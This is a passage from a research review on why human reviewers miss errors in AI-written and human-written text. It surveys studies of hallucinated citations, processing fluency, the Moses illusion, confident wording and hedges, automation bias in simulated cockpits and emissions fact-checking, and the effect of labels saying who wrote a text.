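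Press coverage does not settle this, because it relies on the same analysis. Fortune (2026) attributed its figure of at least 53 papers to GPTZero, as did The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* for its figure of 51. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions an "independent analysis" that found at least 53 papers, but this appears to be GPTZero's count again. The published list is better evidence, because anyone can search for the titles and the placeholder names are obviously wrong.

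According to Shmatko and colleagues, the conference's own policy makes hallucinated references grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance. Computer scientists have since debated whether conferences should retract such papers or let the authors correct them. In the title of her post, Jessica mocks "a prestigious group of machine learning researchers" for agreeing that these references are "not necessarily a big deal". A false reference suggests that the authors never opened the work they cited, which is a reason to check the rest of the paper more carefully, though it does not show that the results are wrong.

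The 1% is not a miss rate, because calculating one would require knowing how many submissions contained fabricated references, including those that referees rejected. Referees may also have noticed some bad references in papers that were accepted anyway, and authors may have added others after the review. GPTZero's published comments concern whether a cited work exists and whether its details match, so the count does not cover real papers that fail to support the claims they are cited for.

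### Comparing the miss rates

The table also includes Wen and colleagues' experiment, with ranges that run from the lowest miss rate before RLHF to the highest after it.

| Study | Reviewers | Material and conditions | Errors | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabir and colleagues | 12 programmers | ChatGPT answers from 2023; 20 minutes for up to eight questions; web search allowed | The model's own | 39% of wrong answers |
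| Friedman and colleagues | 24 professionals | 15 GPT-5 outputs; no time limit reported | Conclusions changed by researchers | 46–75% of wrong outputs |
| Wen and colleagues, questions | 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students | Arguments about a long passage; three minutes each | The model's own | 41–70% of wrong answers |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | 10 students | Python programs; ten minutes each | The model's own | 30–48% of wrong programs |
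| Godlee and colleagues | 221 referees | One medical paper by people | Eight planted weaknesses | About 75% of weaknesses |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418–522 referees per paper | Three medical papers by people; three weeks each | Nine planted major errors per paper | 67–71% of major errors |

An average of these rates would have no clear meaning, because they measure different things. In the experiments with language models, a miss means that someone accepted a faulty answer, as when a programmer accepts one with a single fatal mistake. In the referee studies, a miss is one error that a report did not mention, so a referee who listed three of nine errors missed two thirds of them, even if they recommended rejecting the paper.

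The tasks also differed, because Friedman and colleagues' participants could find the error on the page, while Kabir and colleagues' participants often had to run code. Wrong answers were unusually common in both experiments, at five of eight questions in one and seven of 15 outputs in the other, and participants might search differently when errors are rare. A fair comparison would also need false-alarm rates, which neither Kabir and colleagues nor the referee studies give.

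None of the studies in the table compares how well reviewers catch errors in equally wrong text by people and by language models. Such a test would put the same errors in human and machine-written passages on the same subjects, then measure misses and false alarms for both. Kabir and colleagues also showed participants human answers, but these were accepted solutions, and the study gives no miss rate for wrong human answers. In the study of patient summaries, clinician reviewers flagged 11 inaccuracies in the AI versions and 12 in those by other clinicians. The researchers had not matched the errors, so the similar counts could mean that reviewers caught errors equally well in both, or that one set contained more errors and reviewers missed more of them.

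## Does polished, confident wording cause the misses?

To show that style causes misses, researchers have to change the style of a text, leave its errors in place and see whether reviewers catch fewer of them. Few experiments have done exactly this with machine-written text. Psychologists have studied three habits that could make reviewers miss more errors, though mostly before chatbots existed. People take ease of reading as a sign of truth, overlook a wrong detail that fits its context, and assume that a confident speaker knows the subject.

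### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Good prose is only one source of what psychologists call processing fluency. In their review *Metacognitive experiences as information*, Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021) also list clear print, legible handwriting and a familiar accent.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stood out, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Participants called the harder ones true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often. Colour was unrelated to whether a statement was true, so ease of reading must have made the statements seem truer.

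Easy statements seemed only slightly truer than hard ones. The two averages differed by 0.13 standard deviations (d = 0.13). If you picked one easy and one hard statement at random, the easy one would seem truer about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Repetition has a larger effect. People tend to believe a statement more when they have seen it before, and a common explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process. Dechêne and colleagues combined 70 studies of this effect in a 2010 meta-analysis and found a d of 0.49, which corresponds to about 64% in the same comparison. A reviewer who sees the same false claim in several drafts might come to believe it.

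The colour experiment is the closer comparison for a single polished text, but still a distant one. Polished prose differs from clumsy prose in vocabulary, order and grammar as well as legibility, so its effect could be larger or smaller than 0.13.

### Wrong details that fit their context

Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the story is about Noah. Erickson and Mattson documented this error, known as the Moses illusion, in 1981. Büttner's doctoral thesis, *Moses and the Ark* (2002), tabulates their results along with two decades of later experiments.

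Participants missed the wrong name 52.3% of the time when the questions appeared on a computer screen, one every five seconds. They missed it 35.8% of the time when they answered questions in a booklet, and 26.5% when the booklet asked them to judge statements true or false. The computer version used only four questions with a wrong name. Erickson and Mattson checked that participants knew the facts, so ignorance does not explain these misses.

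People are much more likely to miss a wrong detail when it fits its context. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. Depending on the wording, 26–46% noticed the absurdity when the crash involved a plane, and 73–93% when it involved a bicycle. People readily associate plane crashes with death and burial, so the question sounds more reasonable. A wrong lordship similarly fits the context of an article about a Breton noble family.

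Attention also affects how often people miss errors. In a French experiment by Brédart and Modolo (1988), participants missed the wrong word 34.1% of the time when the sentence emphasised something else, but only 9.2% when it emphasised the wrong word, as in "It was Moses who ...". Van Jaarsveld and colleagues (1997) cut the miss rate from 32.9% to 18.3% by telling participants to put accuracy first. Reder and Kusbit (1991) had participants study the relevant facts just before the test, which made them faster and more accurate in general but no better at spotting the wrong detail.

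These sentences were short and plain, so people who know the facts can miss an error even without polished prose to distract them. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz tested whether ease of reading strengthens the illusion by printing the questions in an easy or a difficult font. With the difficult font, participants noticed more of the misleading questions but also gave fewer correct answers to the sound ones. They had become less willing to trust their first answer, which helped only when that answer was wrong.

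A related finding has failed to replicate. In 2007, Alter and colleagues reported that people solved more trick arithmetic problems when the font was hard to read. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled the data from that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect. This weakens the general idea that difficult text makes people think harder, though it does not refute the font result for the Moses illusion, which used a different task.

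In *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, Hsu and Kaiser (2025) tested another kind of roughness in three studies by adding a typo or a missing word to questions like the one about Moses. The added mistake distracted participants from the error in meaning, and the researchers found no clear evidence that noticing the added mistake led people to read more deeply. If such mistakes distract readers, a language model that corrects an author's spelling could make a factual error slightly easier to find.

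### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

When people cannot check a claim, they often judge it by how sure the source sounds. Price and Stone (2004) called this the confidence heuristic. They asked people to compare two financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. Participants tended to prefer the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities and to think that adviser knew more, even though the more moderate adviser was better calibrated.

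Confidence can make a source less credible once people discover a mistake. Tenney and colleagues (2007) had participants judge the testimony of witnesses, some of whom turned out to be wrong about a detail. The error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it, and a hesitant witness who erred could seem more credible than a confident one. Because this effect depends on someone finding the error, it offers a reviewer little protection against a first confident error, or against an author whose earlier mistakes nobody caught.

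*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, measured how often people relied on an answer to a trivia question when a particular phrase introduced it.

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
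| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be noise. The gap between doubt and certainty is far too large to be noise. The phrases are also realistic, since "I'm not sure" was among the hedges that chat models produced most often. But a reviewer with a full article has much more to go on than people who see only an introductory phrase.

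### Why these shortcuts once worked

Before language models, writing a clear, well-organised text usually took a person effort and skill, and that person may have applied both to getting the facts right. If so, a busy reader had some reason to trust polished work.

Suppose that 80% of the texts a reviewer receives are sound, and that 80% of the sound texts are polished but only 20% of the faulty ones are. About 94% of the polished texts will then be sound, compared with 50% of the rest. Now suppose that writers start using a language model, and 95% of the sound texts and 95% of the faulty ones are polished. Polish no longer helps the reviewer tell them apart, and only 80% of the polished texts are sound, the same as for all texts. A reviewer who trusts polish as much as before will expect about 6 of every 100 polished texts to be faulty, when 20 are.

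These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how closely polish and accuracy used to go together. The argument also assumes that readers keep trusting polish after it stops being informative. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) found that people can unlearn such a habit under the right conditions, and can even learn to treat ease of reading as a sign that a statement is false. This was harder when the ease came from repetition, and what participants learned from statements made easy to read by colour contrast did not carry over to repeated statements.

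Reviewers would need similar experience to change their habits, but they rarely find out which of the polished texts they approved were wrong.

### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested these ideas on real model output in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 online participants 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation for every question. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the probability the model had assigned to it.

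The researchers used AUC to measure how well people or models separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results for the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model | Questions | AUC of the model's probabilities | AUC of readers' estimates |
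|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short-answer trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but their explanations conveyed little of it. On the multiple-choice questions, readers were also overconfident. Readers' estimates of GPT-3.5's accuracy were off by about 29 percentage points on average.

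In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations at three levels of confidence and three lengths, and spread the versions evenly across the questions. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest versions gave only the answer and the model's confidence, in about nine words.

Readers trusted an answer more when it was worded more confidently. They also trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted bare answers least. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, where 0.5 is chance. A reviewer affected in this way would flag fewer answers, both right and wrong.

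This experiment is better evidence about length than Friedman and colleagues' finding that people caught most errors in medium-length outputs, because it paired the same question with explanations of different lengths. But the longer explanations also contained more reasons, so they differed in content as well as style. Content also varied with tone. One "not completely sure" explanation began with a muddled argument about the direction of two colliding carts, then correctly concluded that they would have the same velocity. Readers may have responded to the argument as well as the hedge. Participants also gave probabilities instead of approving or rejecting answers, so the experiment yields no miss rate.

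### Changing only the opening words

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating the effect of wording. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. For each question, most participants saw an answer attributed to a fictional search engine and based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight answers were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems ...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems ..."). The rest of each answer stayed the same.

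Participants who saw AI answers without hedges got 63.9% of the questions right. First-person hedges raised this to 72.8%, a statistically significant improvement. General hedges raised it to 67.9%, which could be chance. People who saw no AI answers did at least as well as any other group, at 74.2%.

An additional analysis separated right AI answers from wrong ones. The table shows its estimates, converted into miss rates and false-alarm rates. The last row shows how often people without AI gave the same wrong answer as the AI, or failed to give the same right one.

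| Answers shown | Accepted a wrong answer | Rejected a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Group with no hedges | 67% | 12% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 56% | 8% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 48% | 11% |
| General group, answers without a hedge | 67% | 5% |
| General group, answers with a hedge | 52% | 17% |
| No AI answer | 35% | 22% |

Within each group, a hedge made participants more likely to reject what they read. The miss rate fell by 8 points in one group and 15 in the other, but the false-alarm rate rose. Participants' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured as d′, stayed at about 1.3 with the first-person hedge and fell from 1.2 to 0.9 with the general one. It was unlikely to improve because the researchers placed the hedges at random, regardless of whether the answer was wrong.

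The first-person group also missed fewer errors in answers without a hedge than the group that saw no hedges. Seeing doubt in some answers may have made these participants more careful with all of them. Kim and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the general group showed no such pattern, so the result needs another test.

The experiment provides good evidence that wording affects whether people accept an error, at least for short medical answers. It compares plain statements with ones that express doubt, so it does not show whether emphatic language would do more harm than a plain "Yes". Not every signal of uncertainty makes people more cautious. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw uncertainty marked on individual tokens agreed with the model more often, and they were more confident in their own answers than a group that saw it marked another way.

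### Polish in longer texts

The evidence is weaker for texts longer than a medical answer, which are what most reviewers handle. Oliveira and colleagues found that their evaluators gave credit for length, formal structure and the number of references. One complained that a clear and complete answer was "too brief". On a question about bus passengers' rights, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat, a French chatbot, wrote 386. The researchers judged that Gemini's extra words added little of value, but the evaluators did not always object to them.

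In another case, Gemini correctly said that a UNESCO charter on AI education did not exist, then listed changes in UNESCO's work as though they answered a question about the charter. None of the evaluators reported this mismatch, although they knew the study's purpose.

Only three evaluators scored the answers. All were members of the research team, and they often disagreed. One gave an answer about a train journey the lowest score for relevance, another gave it a middling score, and the third gave it the highest. The paper is also inconsistent about which chatbots were tested. Its overview of the rounds names Claude and Copilot, but its results discuss DeepSeek and Le Chat. More importantly, the researchers did not vary the style of the answers. Long answers may have scored well because they contained something useful, so the study suggests how polish might mislead people but doesn't show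 that it does.

Atlassian, which sells workplace collaboration software, tested the effect of polish in a randomised experiment and published the results on its website without peer review. Its researchers gave 903 office workers a proposal for reducing the number of requests to an IT help desk. The proposal described a self-help website but no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by the number of requests. One group read a rough version, another read a version polished by an AI tool, and a third read the polished version with the label "Early Draft" and a request for feedback.

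Readers of the unlabelled polished version were 22% less likely to notice the missing plan, 15% less likely to notice the wrong measure, and 18% less willing to give feedback. They were also 1.7 times as likely to believe the author had put in a lot of effort and 2.5 times as likely to consider the draft highly finished. The label and the request for feedback removed almost all of the effect on reviewing.

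Atlassian reports these as relative changes, which are hard to interpret without the underlying rates. A 22% drop could mean that the number of readers out of 100 who caught a flaw fell from 50 in the rough draft to 39, or from ten to about eight. The company gives no margins of error or false-alarm rates, and it used a language model to classify the readers' written comments. It calls older workers and managers "largely immune", but a difference between subgroups can easily arise by chance.

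Readers spent 62% more time on the polished draft and read it 31% more slowly, which does not fit the idea that polish hides flaws by making text easier to read. These figures imply that the draft was also about 12–24% longer, depending on how the company calculated reading speed. The AI tool had replaced plain words with business language and added formatting. If polish did hide the flaws, it more likely did so because the draft looked finished and readers assumed someone had already thought it through. Or the flaws may have been harder to find in a longer, wordier text.

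Atlassian's researchers had expected spelling mistakes and abbreviations to make people read more carefully, but in Hsu and Kaiser's study a typo distracted participants from the error in meaning. Both could be right, because a typo may distract readers from the rest of its sentence, while rough writing throughout a proposal may make them more critical of all of it.

### The rival explanation: too little knowledge or time

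Reviewers might miss errors because they lack the knowledge or time to find them, whatever the text's style. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Steyvers and colleagues, whose participants answered multiple-choice questions after seeing a model's answer and agreed with it 82% of the time. With GPT-3.5, participants got 51% right, almost the same as the model's 52%. When they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

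To estimate what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal probability, the researchers then kept only the responses in which the two happened to agree. Readers' confidence became a better guide to which answers were right, but their own answers did not improve. They could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing the right one. Such wording might still help reviewers flag doubtful text, but they would need more information to correct it.

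Lack of knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because participants in the Moses experiments knew the facts and still missed the errors. Kim and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how much lack of knowledge might explain. On the four questions the AI got wrong, people without AI answered incorrectly 35% of the time, which reflects how hard those questions were. People who saw the AI's unhedged answers were wrong 67% of the time. Seeing a wrong answer therefore raised the error rate by about 32 percentage points, but this includes the effect of being given any answer at all, however it was worded.

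Those participants could use any source they liked, but only 19% of people who saw unhedged AI answers said they based a typical answer on their own web search, compared with 93% of people without AI. The people who saw unhedged AI answers also spent longer on each question (2.1 minutes against 1.6), so lack of time probably doesn't explain their extra errors. Time limits may matter more for reviewers with long queues.

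Style and lack of knowledge can also combine to cause misses. Readers who cannot judge the content have to rely on other cues, such as tone and length, which are always visible. Removing those cues does not give readers the knowledge they lack. When Steyvers and colleagues cut the explanation and left only the answer, readers still did little better than guessing. Even when the answers from Kim and colleagues' search engine included statements of doubt, people accepted about half of the wrong ones.

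## What does automation-bias research explain, and what does it not?

Automation bias may lead some reviewers to accept a wrong answer because it came from a machine, regardless of its wording. Psychologists studied this tendency in aviation long before chatbots existed. By the 1990s, cockpit computers calculated routes, flew much of the journey and warned of faults. These computers were usually right, and researchers wanted to know what pilots would do when the computers were wrong.

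People can make two kinds of error when they use an automated aid. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. If a Wikipedia editor runs a draft through a program that checks dates, overlooking a wrong date that the program left unmarked would be an omission error. Changing a correct date because the program marked it would be a commission error, as would accepting a chatbot's false answer.

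### A computer aid in a simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for both errors in an experiment published in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes, according to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed one button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed others when gauges went into the red.

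Half the students also had a computer aid that reported these events and indicated which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could make mistakes but said that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction six times.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by checking the gauges or map. Nine students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

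| Events | Number | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka does not report the unaided group's score on the six events for which the aided group received wrong instructions, but subtracting the unaided group's other scores from its total gives a score of about six. The unaided students received no instructions, so they had no wrong ones to resist.

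The aid improved performance overall because it was right far more often than wrong. But a student who obeyed it blindly would have scored 88, almost exactly what the aided group achieved. If the aided group had also watched the instruments as closely as the unaided group did, they could have scored about 95. Similarly, in *Automation bias*, a review that concentrates on healthcare, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) note that most research shows computer systems that advise doctors improve performance overall, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors these systems can introduce.

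The 3% figure makes the unaided students seem more reliable than they were. For the six silent events, the researchers counted any response as a detection, even if the student pressed the wrong button. On the 88 ordinary events, where the response had to be correct, the unaided students got only 82% right. The researchers scored the silent events the same way for both groups, so the lenient scoring doesn't explain the difference between 3% and 41%.

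The students underrated the aid. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events and gave the right instruction 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%. People can therefore defer to a machine even when they underestimate its reliability.

Within the aided group, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). This is what the minus sign in Skitka's table means, although her text describes the result as though the students who considered the aid most reliable had made the fewest errors. Suspicion may have helped students avoid errors, or noticing the aid's mistakes may have made them suspicious. Students who felt that the aid had taken responsibility for the gauges and map tended to follow more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66).

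Professional pilots made similar errors in a test described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). During simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a warning display falsely announced an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of fire. Nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine, yet they said on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a separate study, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots who used paper checklists.

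Skitka and her colleagues suggested several reasons for this behaviour. People avoid mental effort when they can, and they may treat the computer as an authority. They also tend to work less hard in a group, and may do the same when they share a task with a computer. If so, adding a second person might not help much. In a later experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that pairs made about as many errors as people working alone. But the second person in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so the experiment was a poor test of two reviewers who both read a text closely.

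In that experiment, neither adding the word "Verify" to every instruction nor telling students that they must verify made a significant difference. Students who had learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students who had ordinary training. They still missed about as many unannounced events as the other students.

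### Complacency and attention

Automation bias overlaps with complacency, an older idea in aviation research. A complacent person monitors an automated system less closely than they should, usually because it has worked well so far. Automation bias concerns what the person decides rather than how closely they watch. A draft screener who stops opening the sources cited by a usually accurate translation tool is complacent, even on a day when every citation is right. The screener shows automation bias if they then approve a wrong citation because the tool supplied it.

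In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and bias both depend on how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks tends to give more attention to those that no machine is handling. In Skitka's experiment, the joystick needed constant attention and the computer did not help with it, so students had good reason to leave the gauges to the computer. A person can also look straight at contradictory evidence without taking it in, so a reviewer who opens a source has not necessarily checked it.

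Parasuraman and Manzey reported these problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Skitka's later experiment is broadly consistent with this, since the students who had learned about the errors still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions.

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the research and found that automation bias occurs when people do a single task, as text reviewers usually do, as well as when tasks compete. The single tasks typically involved making a diagnosis, and the machine's advice was hard to verify. Checking a citation or a technical claim can be hard in the same way, because the reviewer may have to compare several pieces of information.

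How much work a check takes also affects whether "bias" is the right word. In the simulated cockpit, students could check an instruction by glancing at a gauge they knew was accurate. Checking the claim about the La Bourdonnaye family meant finding and reading a nineteenth-century book. If a tool is usually right and a check takes half an hour, accepting its output without checking may be a sensible use of time, even though some errors will get through.

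To show that a machine's advice caused an error, researchers need to know how people would have done without it. Lyell and Coiera found that few studies reported whether automation bias was statistically significant compared with unaided performance. Kim and colleagues made this comparison in an experiment with medical questions, and people were wrong far more often after seeing a wrong AI answer than without AI.

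*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used an advanced language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses. Such results show that people can defer to a language model, but not that its fluent wording makes them defer more. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls such an effect plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

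### Checking figures from company reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task much closer to ordinary fact-checking, with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a value above it that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", followed by the question "Is this correct?"

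Company reports divide emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers a company's own operations, Scope 2 the energy it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect sources such as business travel. The workers completed a short tutorial, and each screen repeated the rules for deciding whether a value was correct.

No AI took part in the experiment itself. The researchers wrote the suggestions, which let them control where the errors appeared, and modelled the errors on real ones by language models. They also varied three conditions at random:

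- For half the workers, the first three suggestions were all correct, and for the other half they were all wrong.
- Half had to type the right value whenever they flagged a suggestion as wrong.
- Half could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Everyone then checked seven more suggestions in random order, four of which were wrong, and the researchers measured performance on all seven. How often workers caught an error depended heavily on what kind of error it was.

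| Error in the AI's suggestion | Share of workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Digits changed, for example two digits confused | 82% |
| Right number for a different year or scope | about 77% |
| Value that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

A worker could find a changed digit by comparing two numbers, but had to read the table's labels to find a wrong year or scope. To find a value that broke the rules, the worker had to understand what the number represented. For instance, a table might give emissions for only part of a company when the rules required the company's total.

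Another result suggests that workers missed the rule-based errors because they lacked knowledge, rather than because they deferred to the AI. The AI made a correct suggestion for a table from the technology company BlackBerry, but recognising that it was correct required knowing two ways of calculating Scope 2 emissions. Most workers (79%) rejected the suggestion, which they would have accepted if they had simply deferred to the AI.

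The figures for each kind of error come from very few tables, so the percentages might be quite different with other company reports. But the gap between errors a worker can see and errors that require understanding to detect is large.

Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on correct ones, so a manager could not use the time spent on an item to tell whether it contained an error. The similar times do not mean that workers overlooked the errors. They caught most of the simpler ones, and finding the right cell and comparing two numbers takes about as long whether the numbers match or not.

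The time workers took had almost no simple correlation with their accuracy. After the researchers accounted for other differences between workers, those who took longer caught more errors and were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct suggestions.

### Early impressions, bonuses and attitudes to AI

The accuracy of the first three suggestions did not clearly affect how workers judged the rest. If automation bias comes from experience of a reliable machine, workers who had just seen three errors should have become more suspicious. Three examples may have been too few to change their minds, or the workers may have checked each value afresh.

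The bonus had no clear effect either. Beck and colleagues suggest that workers may already have been trying hard, or that £0.75 for only the top 10% was too little to motivate them. More effort also would not have helped workers who did not understand the rules.

Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had completed a survey about AI and automation. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. They also rejected correct suggestions more often.

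The experiment favoured sceptics because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. A worker would have scored 57% by rejecting every suggestion and 43% by accepting every one. If only one suggestion in twenty were wrong, flagging more of them would catch more errors but might reduce accuracy, because most of the extra flags could fall on correct values. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptical workers may have differed in other ways that helped them.

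### What the typed correction changed

In *Bias in the Loop*, when workers had to type a corrected value, they flagged fewer suggestions and accepted wrong ones more often. They also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy did not fall. The published abstract leaves out these last two results, so it suggests that the extra work made review worse.

Workers who had to type a correction were slightly more accurate than those who did not, at 68% compared with 66%. After the researchers accounted for other factors, accuracy was about the same in both groups.

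Accuracy stayed the same across four wrong suggestions and three correct ones, so the false-alarm rate must have fallen by more percentage points than the catch rate. Some workers who had to supply a number may have dropped flags to save effort. Others may have dropped them because they looked for the right value and found that the AI already had it. The experiment cannot separate these reasons, but it shows that the requirement made workers less likely to flag both wrong and correct suggestions.

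Whether this is an improvement depends on what happens after an item is flagged. A site might prefer more flags if someone rechecks every flagged item, but if a flag gets someone's contribution deleted, fewer wrong flags may be worth some extra misses.

Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group that extracted the values without AI suggestions. They also told every worker that the suggestions came from an AI. Their experiment therefore shows which errors people miss when they check a supposed AI's work, but it cannot show how many of those misses the suggestions caused, or whether workers would have treated a human colleague's suggestions differently.

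### Labels that say who wrote a text

In most automation-bias experiments, the machine advised someone who had to make a decision. For a reviewer, the machine is often the possible author of the text under review. People may take a computer's advice about a gauge but still think less of an essay if they believe a computer wrote it.

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) showed online workers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a language model. The workers chose the more readable version of a Wikipedia introduction, the better summary of a news article, or the more persuasive paragraph. Some pairs had no labels, some were correctly labeled "Human Generated" and "AI Generated", and some had those labels swapped. The table shows how often workers preferred the text that a person had actually written.

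| Task | No author labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summary | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Workers slightly preferred the AI texts when neither text was labeled, and their guesses about which was which were about as accurate as chance. With labels, they preferred whichever text was labeled as human-written. Correct labels raised the preference for human text by about 15 or 16 percentage points, which the abstract reports as an increase of over 30% because it measures the change relative to the original score.

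This is the opposite of automation bias, but it does not show that an AI label helps people find errors. Zhu and colleagues asked which text people liked better, and found no hallucinations in the sample of AI outputs they examined. A reviewer with the same preference might reject sound text just because it was labeled as AI-written.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, tested whether author labels affect how people judge bad reasoning. They asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles, from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as the claim that something must be right because people have always done it. Each participant saw the same label on every comment, or no label at all. Whatever the label, people had written all the comments with help from AI.

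Participants rated the fallacious comments 3.35 on average when the label was "written by human" and 3.37 when it was "human with AI assistance". The average was 2.59 for "AI with human assistance", 2.53 for "AI" and 2.40 with no label. The labels made no clear difference to ratings of the sound comments. The two more lenient groups also finished sooner, in about 25 minutes instead of 28.

The group that saw no label was about as critical of the fallacies as the group that saw an AI label, so the human label seems to have made people less critical, while the AI label had little effect. Participants had read an introduction to logical fallacies, which may explain why even the unlabelled group judged the fallacies severely. Nahar and colleagues think that people who saw a human label relied more on quick impressions, and their shorter times fit this. But the study measured ratings, so it does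 not show how many fallacious comments a moderator would have approved.

Earlier findings are also mixed. According to Beck and colleagues, people often rely too heavily on automated advice, but they also become wary of an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms people overall. Nahar and colleagues note that readers often rate writing lower when they know AI was involved, whereas people making decisions may prefer an AI's advice. Both reactions affect chatbot users, because a chatbot's answer is a piece of writing and also advice on what to believe.

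### Moderators who do not know the author

Automation bias can affect reviewers only if they believe a machine is involved, so it cannot explain why a moderator or referee approves a confidently stated error that they think a person wrote.

Trust in people could explain some of these misses. A username or a list of authors may make reviewers less critical of a text, as the human label did for Nahar and colleagues' participants. But those participants saw an explicit statement about who wrote each comment, and the researchers had blurred the commenters' names. A username may have a much weaker effect, especially on a site where moderators already expect undisclosed AI text.

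Moderators may also suspect, but not know, that AI wrote a text. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study could usually pick out the ChatGPT answer, but workers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment could not tell human and AI texts apart. Suspicion may lead some moderators to check a text more carefully and others to reject it without checking. The label experiments do not show which response is more common, because their participants did not have to find a source or decide whether to remove someone's contribution.

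### Moderators who check an AI's decisions

The theory fits moderation best when an AI system assesses a post first. The system might recommend removing a post for breaking the site's rules, and a moderator then confirms or overturns the recommendation. The moderator sees the recommendation, knows it came from a machine, and can also read the post. A moderator who confirms a wrong recommendation because it came from the system commits a commission error.

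Omission errors depend on which posts the moderator sees. If moderators read every post and the system highlights suspicious ones, they may pay less attention to the rest, much as Skitka's students missed events that the aid did not announce. If they see only flagged posts, they cannot catch anything the system failed to flag, however hard they concentrate.

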